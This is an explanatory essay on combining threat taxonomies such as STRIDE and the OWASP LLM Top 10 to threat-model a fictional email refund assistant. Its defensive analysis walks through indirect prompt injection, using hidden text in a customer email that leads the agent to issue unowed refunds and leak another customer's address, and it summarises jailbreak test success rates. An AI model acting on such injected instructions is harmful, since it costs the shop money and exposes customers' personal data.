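# Combining threat taxonomies when threat modelling LLM applications

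## What threat modelling is, and what the frameworks list

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with it and what to do about it. Software teams often do it at a whiteboard, preferably early, because a mistake is easier to fix in a drawing than in a running product. The practice is much older than large language models (LLMs), which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 1999, two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, drew up STRIDE, which is still one of the best-known lists of software threats. Since companies began building LLMs into their products, security bodies, vendors and consultants have published many more lists. A team starting on an LLM application today has more lists than it can use, and it is not obvious how they fit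 together.

### The four questions

Much of the field organises threat modelling around four questions that Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains their wording. Teams answer the first, "What are we working on?", with a description, often a diagram. Shostack chose "working on" over "building" because a team asked what it is building may reopen the whole product, including old parts that are hard to change. To answer the second, "What can go wrong?", teams use lists such as STRIDE or "kill chains", which break an attack into stages. In response to the third, "What are we going to do about it?", a team can mitigate a risk with a new control, eliminate it by dropping the feature, accept it, or transfer it to somebody else, such as an insurer.

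The last question is "Did we do a good job?", by which Shostack means both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, preferred "a good enough job" in the *What is threat modeling?* section of the Threat Modeling Manifesto. Shostack accepts that the softer wording suits beginners but thinks it weakens the long-term view, because "good enough" is hard to define.

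A taxonomy, meaning a published and ordered list of threats, vulnerabilities, techniques or harms, helps mainly with the second question. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) lists eight threats for teams that call an LLM. He deliberately limits the list to that question, leaving out defences because they change faster than the threats do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, supplies mitigations with its list of LLM risks (OWASP, 2026), and these help with the third question. A team can also compare its finished findings with a list to partly answer the fourth, though this only tests whether the findings agree with the list. A taxonomy is nearly useless for the first question because its compilers have never seen the system, and teams that use the same list will find different threats if their diagrams differ.

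### Diagrams and trust boundaries

Threat modellers usually draw a data-flow diagram, which systems engineers devised in the 1970s. It has four symbols: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores, and the flows between them. In the early 2000s threat modellers added a fifth, the trust boundary, which marks where data or control passes between parts with different privileges or owners. Attacks tend to happen at these boundaries because a program on one side acts on whatever someone on the other side chooses to write, with more authority than the writer has.

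A threat model depends heavily on where its trust boundaries are drawn. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare application into eight zones of privilege, treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path, and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. This assumption saves a lot of work, but it also means that a misplaced boundary hides a threat completely. Shostack describes a student on one of his courses who thought an LLM's drawing of a system was "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries.

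*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, by the security consultant GTKlondike, contains an early and still useful drawing of an LLM application. It shows three boundaries: between the model and outside sources of text (users, websites, email bodies), between the model and the functions it can trigger, and between the model and private data. Attacks can cross the first boundary in both directions. An attacker can send hostile text to the model, and can also shape the model's output to attack whoever receives it.

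### The refund assistant

The refund assistant is a made-up example. In it, an online shop uses the assistant to answer customers' messages about their orders. The assistant has nine parts.

| Part | Symbol in the diagram | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | External entity | Writes to the shop's support address, as anyone else can |
| Mail intake | Process | Receives each email and passes on its sender, subject and text |
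| Orchestrating code | Process | Assembles the model's input, calls the model and carries out the actions its output requests |
| Hosted model | External entity | Runs at another company, takes in text through an API and returns text |
| Document store | Data store | Holds the refund policy, product manuals and support staff's notes |
| Customer records | Data store | Holds names, addresses, orders and payments |
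| Refund tool | Process | Sends money back to a customer |
| Reply channel | Process | Sends emails in the shop's name |
| Logs | Data store | Keep the model's inputs and outputs and every action |

When an email comes in, the orchestrating code looks up the sender in the customer records and searches the document store for passages relevant to the complaint. Fetching stored text to add to the model's input is called retrieval. The code then combines the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the passages, the customer's record and the email into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model may output a reply to the customer or a request to refund an order. The code carries out the refund without a person's approval, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this process until the case is closed. The assistant is an agent because the model's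 output selects the actions and can do so over several steps.

Four trust boundaries are easy to draw:

- The mail boundary lies between the customer and the mail intake. Anyone on the internet can send text across it.
- The provider boundary lies between the orchestrating code and the hosted model. Every call takes customer data out of the shop.
- The data boundary lies around the document store, the customer records and the logs. The orchestrating code can read every customer's record, while each customer has a right only to their own. The people who may edit a support note or read a log are different again.
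- The action boundary lies between the orchestrating code and the refund tool and reply channel. Here text turns into a payment or a letter.

The provider boundary exists because the shop calls somebody else's model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes teams that do this from those that train a model and those that operate a downloaded one, and notes that callers need to worry about what each call discloses. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a concern about what the provider reports back to the customer, since most research trusts its claims about which model ran and how many tokens it consumed. For the action boundary, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it.

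### The line that runs through the prompt

A fifth boundary has no obvious place in the drawing. The arrow from the orchestrating code to the model carries a single text, parts of which come from the shop and parts from strangers. Zhou and colleagues, who describe five trust boundaries for hosted models, put one of them inside this text. It separates the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party content, in descending order of privilege. Nothing in current models enforces this boundary, because all three arrive as tokens in the same sequence.

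In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix by comparing it with an attack on databases. If a web form pastes a visitor's input into a database command, the visitor can smuggle in commands of their own. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which put the input in a slot that the database engine never executes. An LLM has no such slot. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve it. Developers can make the attack less likely to succeed by marking the CV as data or training the model to give their own instructions priority, but he doubts that anything will prevent it entirely.

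Input that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It is direct when the attacker types into the chat, and indirect when the instructions arrive in material that the model processes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives web pages, documents, emails and tickets as examples of such material. An injection emailed to the refund assistant is therefore indirect, even though the sender is also the person the assistant serves. Real products have had this problem. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes a scenario in which an attacker uses a catalogued flaw, CVE-2024-5184, to inject prompts into an LLM email assistant and reach sensitive information.

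Shostack holds that data-flow diagrams need no extension for LLMs, and he is right about the symbols, since the existing ones can represent the refund assistant. But they show where data travels, and the difficulty here is tracking who wrote each part of it. Automatic tools have the same problem. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) reports that CodeQL and Semgrep, which trace untrusted input through source code, treat the output of an LLM call as opaque and so lose any flow that passes through the model.

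The Manifesto advises against looking for one perfect representation, so alongside the ordinary diagram a team can draw the prompt part by part and note who can write each part. For the refund assistant, the developers write the instructions, anyone with editing rights can change a passage from the document store, and anyone can write the email. Customers fill in their own names and delivery notes, so the customer record is less safe than it looks.

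The surrounding code has to handle the mixture. David C passes on a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this would let the assistant do only one thing, which is to refund the sender's own order within the shop's policy. The orchestrating code would check both conditions and also verify the sender, since email addresses are easy to forge. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers a wider range of attacks, similarly concludes that many practical failures are familiar ones, such as excessive privilege and weak input validation, and that the model should not serve as the security boundary.

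### One email, five terms

Suppose a customer emails the shop to complain about a lost parcel. Below the complaint, in white text on a white background, they add that a supervisor has already approved the case and that the assistant should refund the customer's last three orders in full. The assistant refunds all three, although two of those parcels arrived safely.

The threat is the possibility that somebody's email causes the assistant to pay out money that the shop does not owe. It existed before anyone wrote the email. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses *threat* similarly, for any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system.

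A vulnerability is a flaw or design property that lets the threat happen, and the refund assistant has at least two. The prompt mixes the email with the shop's instructions, and the refund tool pays without checking the order against the policy. Both can be triggered without an attacker, and NIST's definition of *threat source* includes situations that trigger a vulnerability by accident. For example, an honest customer might do this by pasting in an old message from the shop ("we have approved your refund").

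The technique is how the attacker carries out the threat, in this case indirect prompt injection through hidden text. Another attacker could reach the same result by planting a false policy in the document store, which would be a different technique for the same threat.

NIST defines risk by a threat's potential impact and likelihood. Suppose, with invented figures, that two such emails arrive each month, one in four succeeds, and each success costs £80. The expected loss is £40 a month. If the refund tool also handles business accounts and a success costs £8,000, the expected loss rises to £4,000 a month, although the threat, vulnerabilities and technique are the same. The likelihood is usually a guess. Shostack + Friends Blog criticises guidance that tells readers to estimate what attackers will do, when those readers may know no more about it than the people who wrote the guidance. OWASP's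 own ranking does not simply follow the number of past attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection kept first place although relatively few incidents have been recorded.

Harm is the damage itself, which here is the money the shop lost on two parcels that had arrived. If the hidden text had contained an instruction to reveal another customer's address, the harm would have fallen on that customer and would not appear in the shop's accounts.

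### What each framework lists

A framework is a taxonomy plus any procedure supplied for using it. The main frameworks differ in which of these things they record, and the same email can be classified in all of them.

| Framework | What one entry is | Entry nearest to the malicious email |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A broad category of threat, one for each of six security properties | Elevation of privilege |
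| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A security risk with a rank | Prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique, under the attacker's immediate goal (the tactic) | LLM prompt injection |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | A class of attack, by the attacker's goals and means | Indirect prompt injection |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A weakness in a product, which can become a vulnerability | CWE-1427, on unsafe construction of prompts |
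| PHANTOM-B | A threat, as a cue for discussion | Prompt injection |
| LINDDUN | A category of threat to privacy | Data disclosure, if the reply contains someone else's record |

"Prompt injection" appears in most of these rows, but the entries mostly describe different aspects of it. The ATLAS entry describes how an attacker proceeds, which is useful to someone who writes tests. The CWE entry describes a fault in how a program builds its prompts, which helps whoever has to change the code. OWASP's rank is an opinion about urgency across the industry. A team that records each entry as a separate threat will count one email several times, but if it keeps only one entry, it will lose either the cause or the method.

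The names can also mislead more seriously, by suggesting the wrong weakness. MITRE's *CWE-1427* gives "prompt injection" as an attack-oriented term for modifying prompts, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". Its notes add that when a prompt draws on untrustworthy third-party sources, as can happen in indirect injection, the root cause may be a different weakness. CWE-1427 may therefore be the wrong entry for the refund email, even though it looks like the obvious match, and someone would have to examine the assistant's code to find out.

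Some entries do duplicate each other across frameworks. Shostack points out that OWASP's entries for sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage are both special cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) describes teams that work through a catalogue and rediscover threats they had already found with STRIDE. Shostack sells training and promotes a competing list, so his general verdict on the catalogues deserves some caution, but anyone can check the overlap between those entries.

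Entries in the same list can also be different kinds of thing. The 2026 OWASP list, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, labels prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation as "risks". Prompt injection is something an attacker does, excessive agency is a property of the design, and misinformation is an outcome that can occur without an attacker. Before comparing two entries, a team has to work out whether each one names an event, a flaw, a method or a loss.

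## STRIDE applied to the parts of an LLM application

STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each threat violates a property that a secure system should have. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs the threats with these properties in a table for teaching Microsoft's developers. Microsoft had found that brainstorming works much better with some structure. The definitions below follow Shostack's, with examples from the refund assistant.

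| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | A stranger forges a customer's address and asks about that customer's order |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Somebody changes the refund period in the policy document |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have done something | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the shop cannot prove otherwise |
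| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service | Thousands of long emails use up the shop's budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining capabilities without permission | A customer obtains a refund that only a supervisor may approve |

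### STRIDE-per-element

STRIDE's six categories alone give a team little guidance for examining a whole system, so Microsoft applied them to each element of the data-flow diagram in turn, a method called STRIDE-per-element. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* justifies the method on the grounds that the threats to an element stay the same as long as the design does, each category has standard mitigations, and only some categories apply to each type of element. In 2006, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues published a list of which categories apply to each type in *Threat Modeling*.

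| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | If it holds logs | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

The entry about logs comes from Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What Does STRIDE Have to Do with Threat Modeling*. Logs are almost always the defence against repudiation, so an attacker may flood a log so they can deny an action later.

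The refund assistant has two external entities, four processes and three data stores, one of which holds logs. That makes 38 combinations of part and category, and every data flow adds three more. A team can dismiss many of them in a few seconds. Hernan and colleagues admit that the procedure cannot prove a system secure, even if a team deals with every combination. Nobody can yet show that parts which are individually immune to a threat stay immune when combined.

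### The refund tool, the document store and the model

The refund tool is a process, so all six categories apply:

- **Spoofing.** A program that posed as the tool would receive customers' payment details, and one that posed as the orchestrating code could order payments.
- **Tampering.** An employee with access to the tool's settings could raise the refund limit.
- **Repudiation.** If the tool records the amount but not the email that led to it, the shop cannot settle a dispute about who asked for the money.
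- **Information disclosure.** An error message might reveal whether a given order exists.
- **Denial of service.** A burst of requests might use up the day's payment allowance, and honest customers would have to wait.
- **Elevation of privilege.** The tool might refund an order that the sender has no right to have refunded.

A competent analyst could write most of this list without knowing anything about language models. The model matters most for elevation of privilege, but even there the fix is an ordinary check of the request against the order and the policy.

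According to the table, the document store is subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Tampering is probably the worst, because a false line in the refund policy affects every case where the search returns it, whereas a malicious email usually affects one. Support staff's notes may contain remarks about named customers, which the model could repeat to somebody else. An attacker who can add documents could also deny service by adding so many near-copies of one passage that the search returns them instead of the policy.

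Microsoft leaves out elevation of privilege because it says the threat doesn't really apply to static stores. Leaving it out is less safe in an LLM application, because the orchestrating code copies stored passages into the prompt, where the model may follow them as instructions. Somebody with the right to edit a product manual may therefore gain the power to issue refunds. An analyst can still find this threat by examining the orchestrating code, which is a process, but only by following the text from one element into the next. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem with joined parts.

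The hosted model is an external entity, for which the table lists only spoofing and repudiation. An impostor server could answer the shop's calls, collect customer data and send back fake refund requests. The provider might deny having returned the output that triggered a payment, leaving the shop with only its own logs as evidence. If the shop ran a downloaded model on its own servers, it would draw the model as a process and consider all six categories, but the same malicious email would work just as well.

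Drawing the model outside the system has an advantage, although it looks like a defect in the method. Hernan and colleagues represent client machines as external entities because an attacker can do anything there. A team that treats the model this way has to assume that it might return any text. The team then looks for tampering in the flows to and from the model, and for elevation of privilege in the orchestrating code and the refund tool, which the shop can change.

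### Filing the malicious email

The malicious email, with its hidden claim of a supervisor's approval, could fit at least three categories. The choice matters because teams use the category to work out what kind of control they need.

| Category | Case for it | Control it suggests | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The hidden text passes for the word of a supervisor | Authentication: the code accepts approvals only from the shop's own approval system | Instructions that claim nobody's authority |
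| Tampering | The hidden text changes what the model receives and returns | Integrity: the code filters the email and marks it as data | Wordings that the filter does not recognise |
| Elevation of privilege | The customer gets a refund that nobody authorised | Authorization: the refund tool checks the order against the policy | Harm within the assistant's permissions, such as an abusive reply |

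Spoofing describes the lie in the email well, but the usual control, checking the sender, doesn't help because the attacker is a real customer writing from their own address. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) classify a malicious email that makes an agent carry out a hidden instruction as tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, but not spoofing. They put a malicious web page that alters a model's behaviour in the same categories, except elevation of privilege. Both attacks are indirect prompt injection, so the technique alone does not determine the categories.

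*Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) classifies prompt injection as tampering, treating it as a modification of the model's input, and proposes input validation and integrity checks. But the customer was entitled to write this email and it arrived unchanged, so a digital signature on it would verify. Tampering better describes someone editing a document in the store.

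Tete also suggests paraphrasing the untrusted text, which may break up an injected instruction, and enclosing it in delimiters. As David C explains, such marking only makes an attack less likely to succeed, so Tete overstates its effect in saying that delimiters force the model to treat the text strictly as data.

Elevation of privilege is the best single category for the refund email because it leads to a check in the refund tool. That check works whether or not the model follows the hidden text. It also blocks the refund when an honest customer asks for one they are not due and the model wrongly agrees. It does not stop an injection from making the assistant insult a customer or reveal a note that the assistant is allowed to read.

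Hernan and colleagues classed an attack as tampering, though they could have modelled it as denial of service, and told readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology". They also welcomed a little redundancy. This is good advice for finding threats, because it doesn't matter which category led someone to think of the email. It is riskier for choosing controls, because a team that records the email only as tampering may buy a filter but still let the refund tool pay any refund specified in the model's output.

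### A wrong answer that nobody caused

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle. The policy allows 30 days and the search finds the right passage, but the assistant answers 60. Nobody has impersonated anyone, altered any data or gained any permission, and the customer has learned nothing confidential. If the shop later denies having promised 60 days, a dispute about repudiation may follow, but it would be a consequence of the error.

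The kettle reply might fit under availability, but under no other property. Hernan and colleagues describe available systems as ones that are ready when needed and "perform acceptably", and a false statement about the returns policy is arguably not acceptable performance. But the team would then look at controls for denial of service, and the ones Tete lists, rate limiting and traffic analysis, would not prevent the kettle reply. A better control would be for the code to insert the return period from the policy document, so that the model never has to state it. Someone working through denial of service is also unlikely to think of an email that is polite and on time but wrong.

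### Three attempts to adapt the categories

Several researchers have tried to fit STRIDE to machine learning by redefining its terms. In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani redefined the six security properties. Moia and colleagues kept the usual threats and described how each applies to LLM systems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) reused the name *STRIDE-AI* without citing the earlier work, and replaced each category with a failure specific to AI.

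| Category | Mauri and Damiani: property to protect | Moia and colleagues: threat | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz: threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The model verifiably produced the output | Impersonating a user, developer or administrator | Impersonating a model |
| Tampering | No unauthorised party changes or adds to the information used | Manipulating data, model inputs or outputs, or the model's environment | Poisoning the data or the model |
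| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Attacking unnoticed because logging or authentication is inadequate | Losing the record of where an output came from |
| Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Extracting sensitive information from the model | Reconstructing training data from the model |
| Denial of service | The model computes useful outputs | Exhausting resources or flooding the API | Exhausting resources |
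| Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can use the model | Gaining unauthorised control of the model or system | Bypassing the model's safety training |

Of the three, only *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) covers the kettle reply. It requires a model's outputs to be useful, to be "clearly distinguishable from random noise" and to reflect the model's intended purpose. The reply is easy to tell from noise, but a wrong return period does not reflect that purpose. The paper's definition of authorization suits LLM applications less well, because the malicious email satisfies it. The shop wants customers to write in, so the sender is an authorised party presenting an input.

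Mauri and Damiani's method starts from assets, such as training data, trained models and software libraries. For each asset, the analyst works out how it could fail, which properties the failure would violate, and so which STRIDE threats apply. They try the method on a solar-energy company that predicts equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign their readings, which makes it hard to insert false ones. But the company adds the training labels afterwards, so the signatures do not stop anyone from swapping the labels on genuine readings. This is a useful finding, though an analyst who drew the labelling step as a separate process might well have reached it with ordinary STRIDE. Most of the assets in the method belong to whoever trains the model, so it has little practical use for a team that calls a hosted model.

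Moia and colleagues change STRIDE the least, and a team that already knows it could use their version at once. For example, they extend tampering to retrieved documents and the model's inputs and outputs while keeping its original meaning. But all six of their descriptions begin with an adversary, so none of them covers the kettle reply.

The 2026 version is narrower than ordinary STRIDE, so a team that used it instead would miss threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's example of information disclosure is querying a model repeatedly to reconstruct its training data. The refund assistant is more likely to leak another customer's record that the code has retrieved. Their description of spoofing covers fake model services but not the stranger with the forged email address.

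Their reading of elevation of privilege is the most problematic. They equate it with bypassing the safety training that makes a model decline prohibited requests, citing the "DAN" prompts people have used to get prohibited content from chatbots. But the refund email contains no prohibited request, since paying refunds is the assistant's job. A model that declined every prohibited request could still pay this customer. Conversely, someone who gets a chatbot to write prohibited text may not gain access to anything. Different parties are also responsible for the two problems, because the provider trains the model and the shop decides what the refund tool will pay.

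### The STRIDE-AI case study

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz include their table in a six-phase procedure: defining the scope, finding the assets, modelling threats, assessing vulnerabilities, testing the system by attacking it, and reporting with the most urgent fixes first. They tried the procedure on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta. The chatbot used retrieved documents to answer questions about a fictional company's products, and its prompt included customer emails. It resembled the refund assistant, except that it did not issue refunds.

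The researchers wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five groups, and ran each prompt three times because a model's output varies. Two reviewers judged the 150 responses, counting an attack as successful if the model strayed from its task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents, enclosed the emails in delimiters and tested again.

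| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to break the rules | 70% | 10% |
| Instructions split across an email | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulation of the context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Injection through retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The percentages must be approximate, because 75% of 30 runs is 22.5. The fall is still large, which suggests that simple measures can stop many ready-made attacks on a small model. It is less clear how well they would work against a determined attacker, because the paper reports no attempt to rewrite the prompts to get round the delimiters.

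The experiment tests the chatbot's defences, not the taxonomy. Only the defences changed between the two rounds, and they would have worked equally well however the researchers had chosen them. To test the taxonomy, researchers could give the same system to two groups of analysts, one using ordinary STRIDE and one using the adapted version, and compare the threats each group found. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that their threat model "correctly predicted" indirect prompt injection as a critical risk. But they already had good reason to expect it, because they cite a 2023 paper that had demonstrated the attack and use OWASP's list, which puts prompt injection first.

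The case study also fits its own categories poorly. The researchers filed the email attack under bypassing safety training, yet both of their fixes changed how the application prepares its input. In their main example, the model's response to a malicious email contains a statement that it has made the customer an administrator, followed by a list of users and passwords. The paper describes no tool that would have let the chatbot change the customer's privileges or retrieve the list. The model may have made up the whole response, in which case no one gained any privileges. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that one sandbox and one model are a narrow basis, and that their risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

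### Whether STRIDE is enough

The trouble with the email and the kettle reply belongs to a more general argument that STRIDE is insufficient for LLMs. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts who use STRIDE look for ways in which a part of a system could lose one of six security properties.
2. An LLM's behaviour depends on its training data and on all the text in its prompt, so it can go wrong even when the code is correct and everyone keeps to their permissions.
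3. Some of these failures violate none of the six properties, or violate one only on a reading so loose that it would not bring the failure to mind.
4. Analysts who rely on STRIDE will therefore miss some important threats to LLM applications.

The opening premise describes STRIDE fairly. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz support the claim about behaviour by pointing out that secure code does not make a model secure if someone has poisoned its training data. But they go too far in saying that traditional methods are only for deterministic systems, because STRIDE diagrams have always included people, who are not deterministic either.

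The argument depends largely on how one interprets the third premise. The kettle reply supports the premise well, but prompt injection supports it only weakly, because it could fit too many categories rather than too few, and several of them would lead an analyst to a useful control.

The conclusion also depends on what analysts notice. In *Threat Modeling Thursday*, Shostack (2020) discusses an attack in which someone adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model classes a normal scan as abnormal. He readily calls this tampering, but would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover such attacks unless the analysts had special training. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it is informative because he has taught STRIDE for years. A threat may fit a category once someone has described it, even if the category would not have helped anyone think of it. Shostack left open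 whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or to draw up a new model, and has since written PHANTOM-B.

Defenders of STRIDE can reply that an LLM application consists mostly of parts other than the model. Only two of the refund assistant's 38 combinations concern the model. Moia and colleagues list 14 threats to an LLM application in the cloud. By a rough count, nine of them, including stolen credentials, dishonest insiders and missing logs, could affect almost any cloud application. According to their table, six of the 14 have no equivalent in OWASP's LLM list, so a team that replaced STRIDE with that list would risk overlooking them.

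This reply is correct, but it does not show that STRIDE alone would have found all 14 threats, because Moia and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences before they sorted anything into categories. Most of the threats also may not account for most of the losses. The sensible course is to keep STRIDE for the whole system and add something specific to the model.

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, argues that a model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same system. The refund assistant's model is an asset because attackers may want its system prompt or the computing time that the shop pays for. It is a control when its output decides whether a complaint meets the refund policy. It is a threat actor in the sense that designers should plan for its output to be malicious, whether because of an injection or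 an ordinary malfunction. All three roles share one symbol in the diagram, and a team that goes through that symbol once will probably think of only one of them.

To defend against the model as a threat actor, nccdavid recommends building controls around it, restricting its privileges much as David C's rule does, and splitting the work between two models. One model takes requests from trusted users and can call tools. The other processes untrusted text and has no access to tools or confidential data. Ordinary code puts the second model's output directly into the reply, so the model with the tools never receives it. The shop could handle product manuals this way, but the customer's email is harder because it is both the request the assistant has to act on and the text the shop has most reason to distrust.

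The same approach covers failures without an attacker. In nccdavid's example, a model shuts down a factory when it detects a danger to life. It might fail because somebody manipulated it or because it made a mistake, and the remedy in either case is a separate, deterministic check for known dangerous conditions. He concludes that these systems do not necessarily require novel security practices. That seems right for the refund tool, since a fixed rule can compare an order with the policy. A fixed rule that recognises a false sentence in a reply is harder to write, unless the shop knows in advance which facts, such as the return period, the code should supply itself.

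## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications

The kettle reply does not fit well into any STRIDE category, but the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covers it under misinformation. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* compares this list to the original OWASP Top 10, which ranks the most critical risks to web applications. OWASP published the third version of the LLM list in early August 2026. It gives attack scenarios and mitigations for each risk, and an appendix maps the risks to nine other frameworks.

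### The ten risks

The definitions below condense and supplement those in Infosecurity Magazine, SC Media and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Rank | Risk | Meaning | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | The malicious email |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data through an unauthorised channel | A reply contains another customer's address |
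| 3 | Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | The refund tool pays for any order, and nobody approves the payment |
| 4 | Supply chain | Third-party models, data or components may be faulty or malicious | The shop relies on the provider's model and on ordinary software libraries |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts a model or the data that shapes it | Mostly the provider's problem, because the shop trains nothing |
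| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use causes outages or large bills, or lets someone copy the model | A confusing email keeps the code calling the model again and again |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output is credible enough to influence a person or program | The kettle reply |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users obtain instructions, tool descriptions or other text that developers meant to hide | A customer gets the assistant to recite its refund instructions |
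| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws affect searches that compare texts by meaning | Applies only if the document search uses embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without adequate checks | A reply contains an image link that sends data to an attacker when the customer's mail program loads it |

OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly than is usual. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its definition includes input from legitimate users. If a customer pastes in "we have approved your refund" in good faith and gets paid, that would therefore count as prompt injection, even though there is no attacker.

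Some of the entries overlap when they are applied to tampering with the document store. Adding a false refund policy seems to fit the poisoning entry, but SC Media describes the poisoning of retrieval results under vector and embedding weaknesses, and Invicti discusses instructions planted in stored documents under prompt injection. A team need not spend long choosing between the entries, because restricting who can edit the documents helps in all three cases.

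Unbounded consumption can come from a single request as well as from a flood of messages. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that an agent can turn one request into dozens or hundreds of operations, for example by repeatedly retrying a failed step. The refund assistant calls the model repeatedly until a case is closed, so a single email could run up a large bill even if the shop limited emails per hour. The shop also needs a limit on steps per case and a cap on spending.

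### Attacks, faults and consequences

Most entries in the list are attacks, design faults or consequences. Prompt injection and poisoning are usually things an attacker does. Excessive agency, improper output handling, and vector and embedding weaknesses are design faults that exist before anyone attacks. Misinformation, sensitive information disclosure and hidden context exposure are consequences that can follow from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

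The other two entries are harder to classify. "Unbounded consumption" covers both a fault, the lack of limits, and its consequences. "Supply chain" is a place where problems can start, so a team learns where to look but not what kind of failure to expect.

This mixture means that one incident can belong under several entries at once. Suppose a customer writes from her own address about a late parcel. In hidden text, she adds that order 48213 belongs to her household, and that the assistant should refund it and confirm the buyer's name and address. The order actually belongs to a stranger. The attack then goes as follows:

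1. The orchestrating code puts the email into the prompt. The model follows the hidden text and requests a refund for order 48213. This is prompt injection.
2. The refund tool pays without checking whose order it is. The money goes back to the stranger's card, so the attacker gains nothing from the payment, but the shop loses it. This is excessive agency.
3. The tool returns a confirmation that includes the stranger's name and address. The code adds this to the prompt, the model copies it into a reply, and the reply channel sends it to the attacker. This is sensitive information disclosure.

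A team working down the list would start with the prompt injection, perhaps by filtering out hidden text. The filter would not stop an honest customer who mistypes an order number from receiving a stranger's address. Leaving the address out of the tool's confirmation would stop this leak, but the shop would still lose the money. The best single fix is to check that the order belongs to the sender, since this blocks both the payment and the confirmation. This check comes under excessive agency, although the attack begins with prompt injection.

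OWASP gives similar advice. Invicti quotes the 2026 edition as telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody does fool it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, recommends that downstream systems authorise every request themselves rather than rely on the model to decide. It also suggests that a tool that posts to social media should ask the user for approval first. In the shop's case the user is the attacker, so a member of staff would have to give the approval instead.

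Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objects to this emphasis on containment. He told ReversingLabs that companies will respond by adding more gates and approval steps, which cannot secure an agent because it behaves slightly differently on every run. He prefers systems that detect their failures quickly and adapt. He is right that the shop cannot approve every possible reply in advance. But a refund request consists of little more than an order number and an amount, and a fixed rule can check those however the model arrived at them. Detecting a failure afterwards would also be too late if the assistant had already sent out a stranger's address.

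### How OWASP ranked the risks

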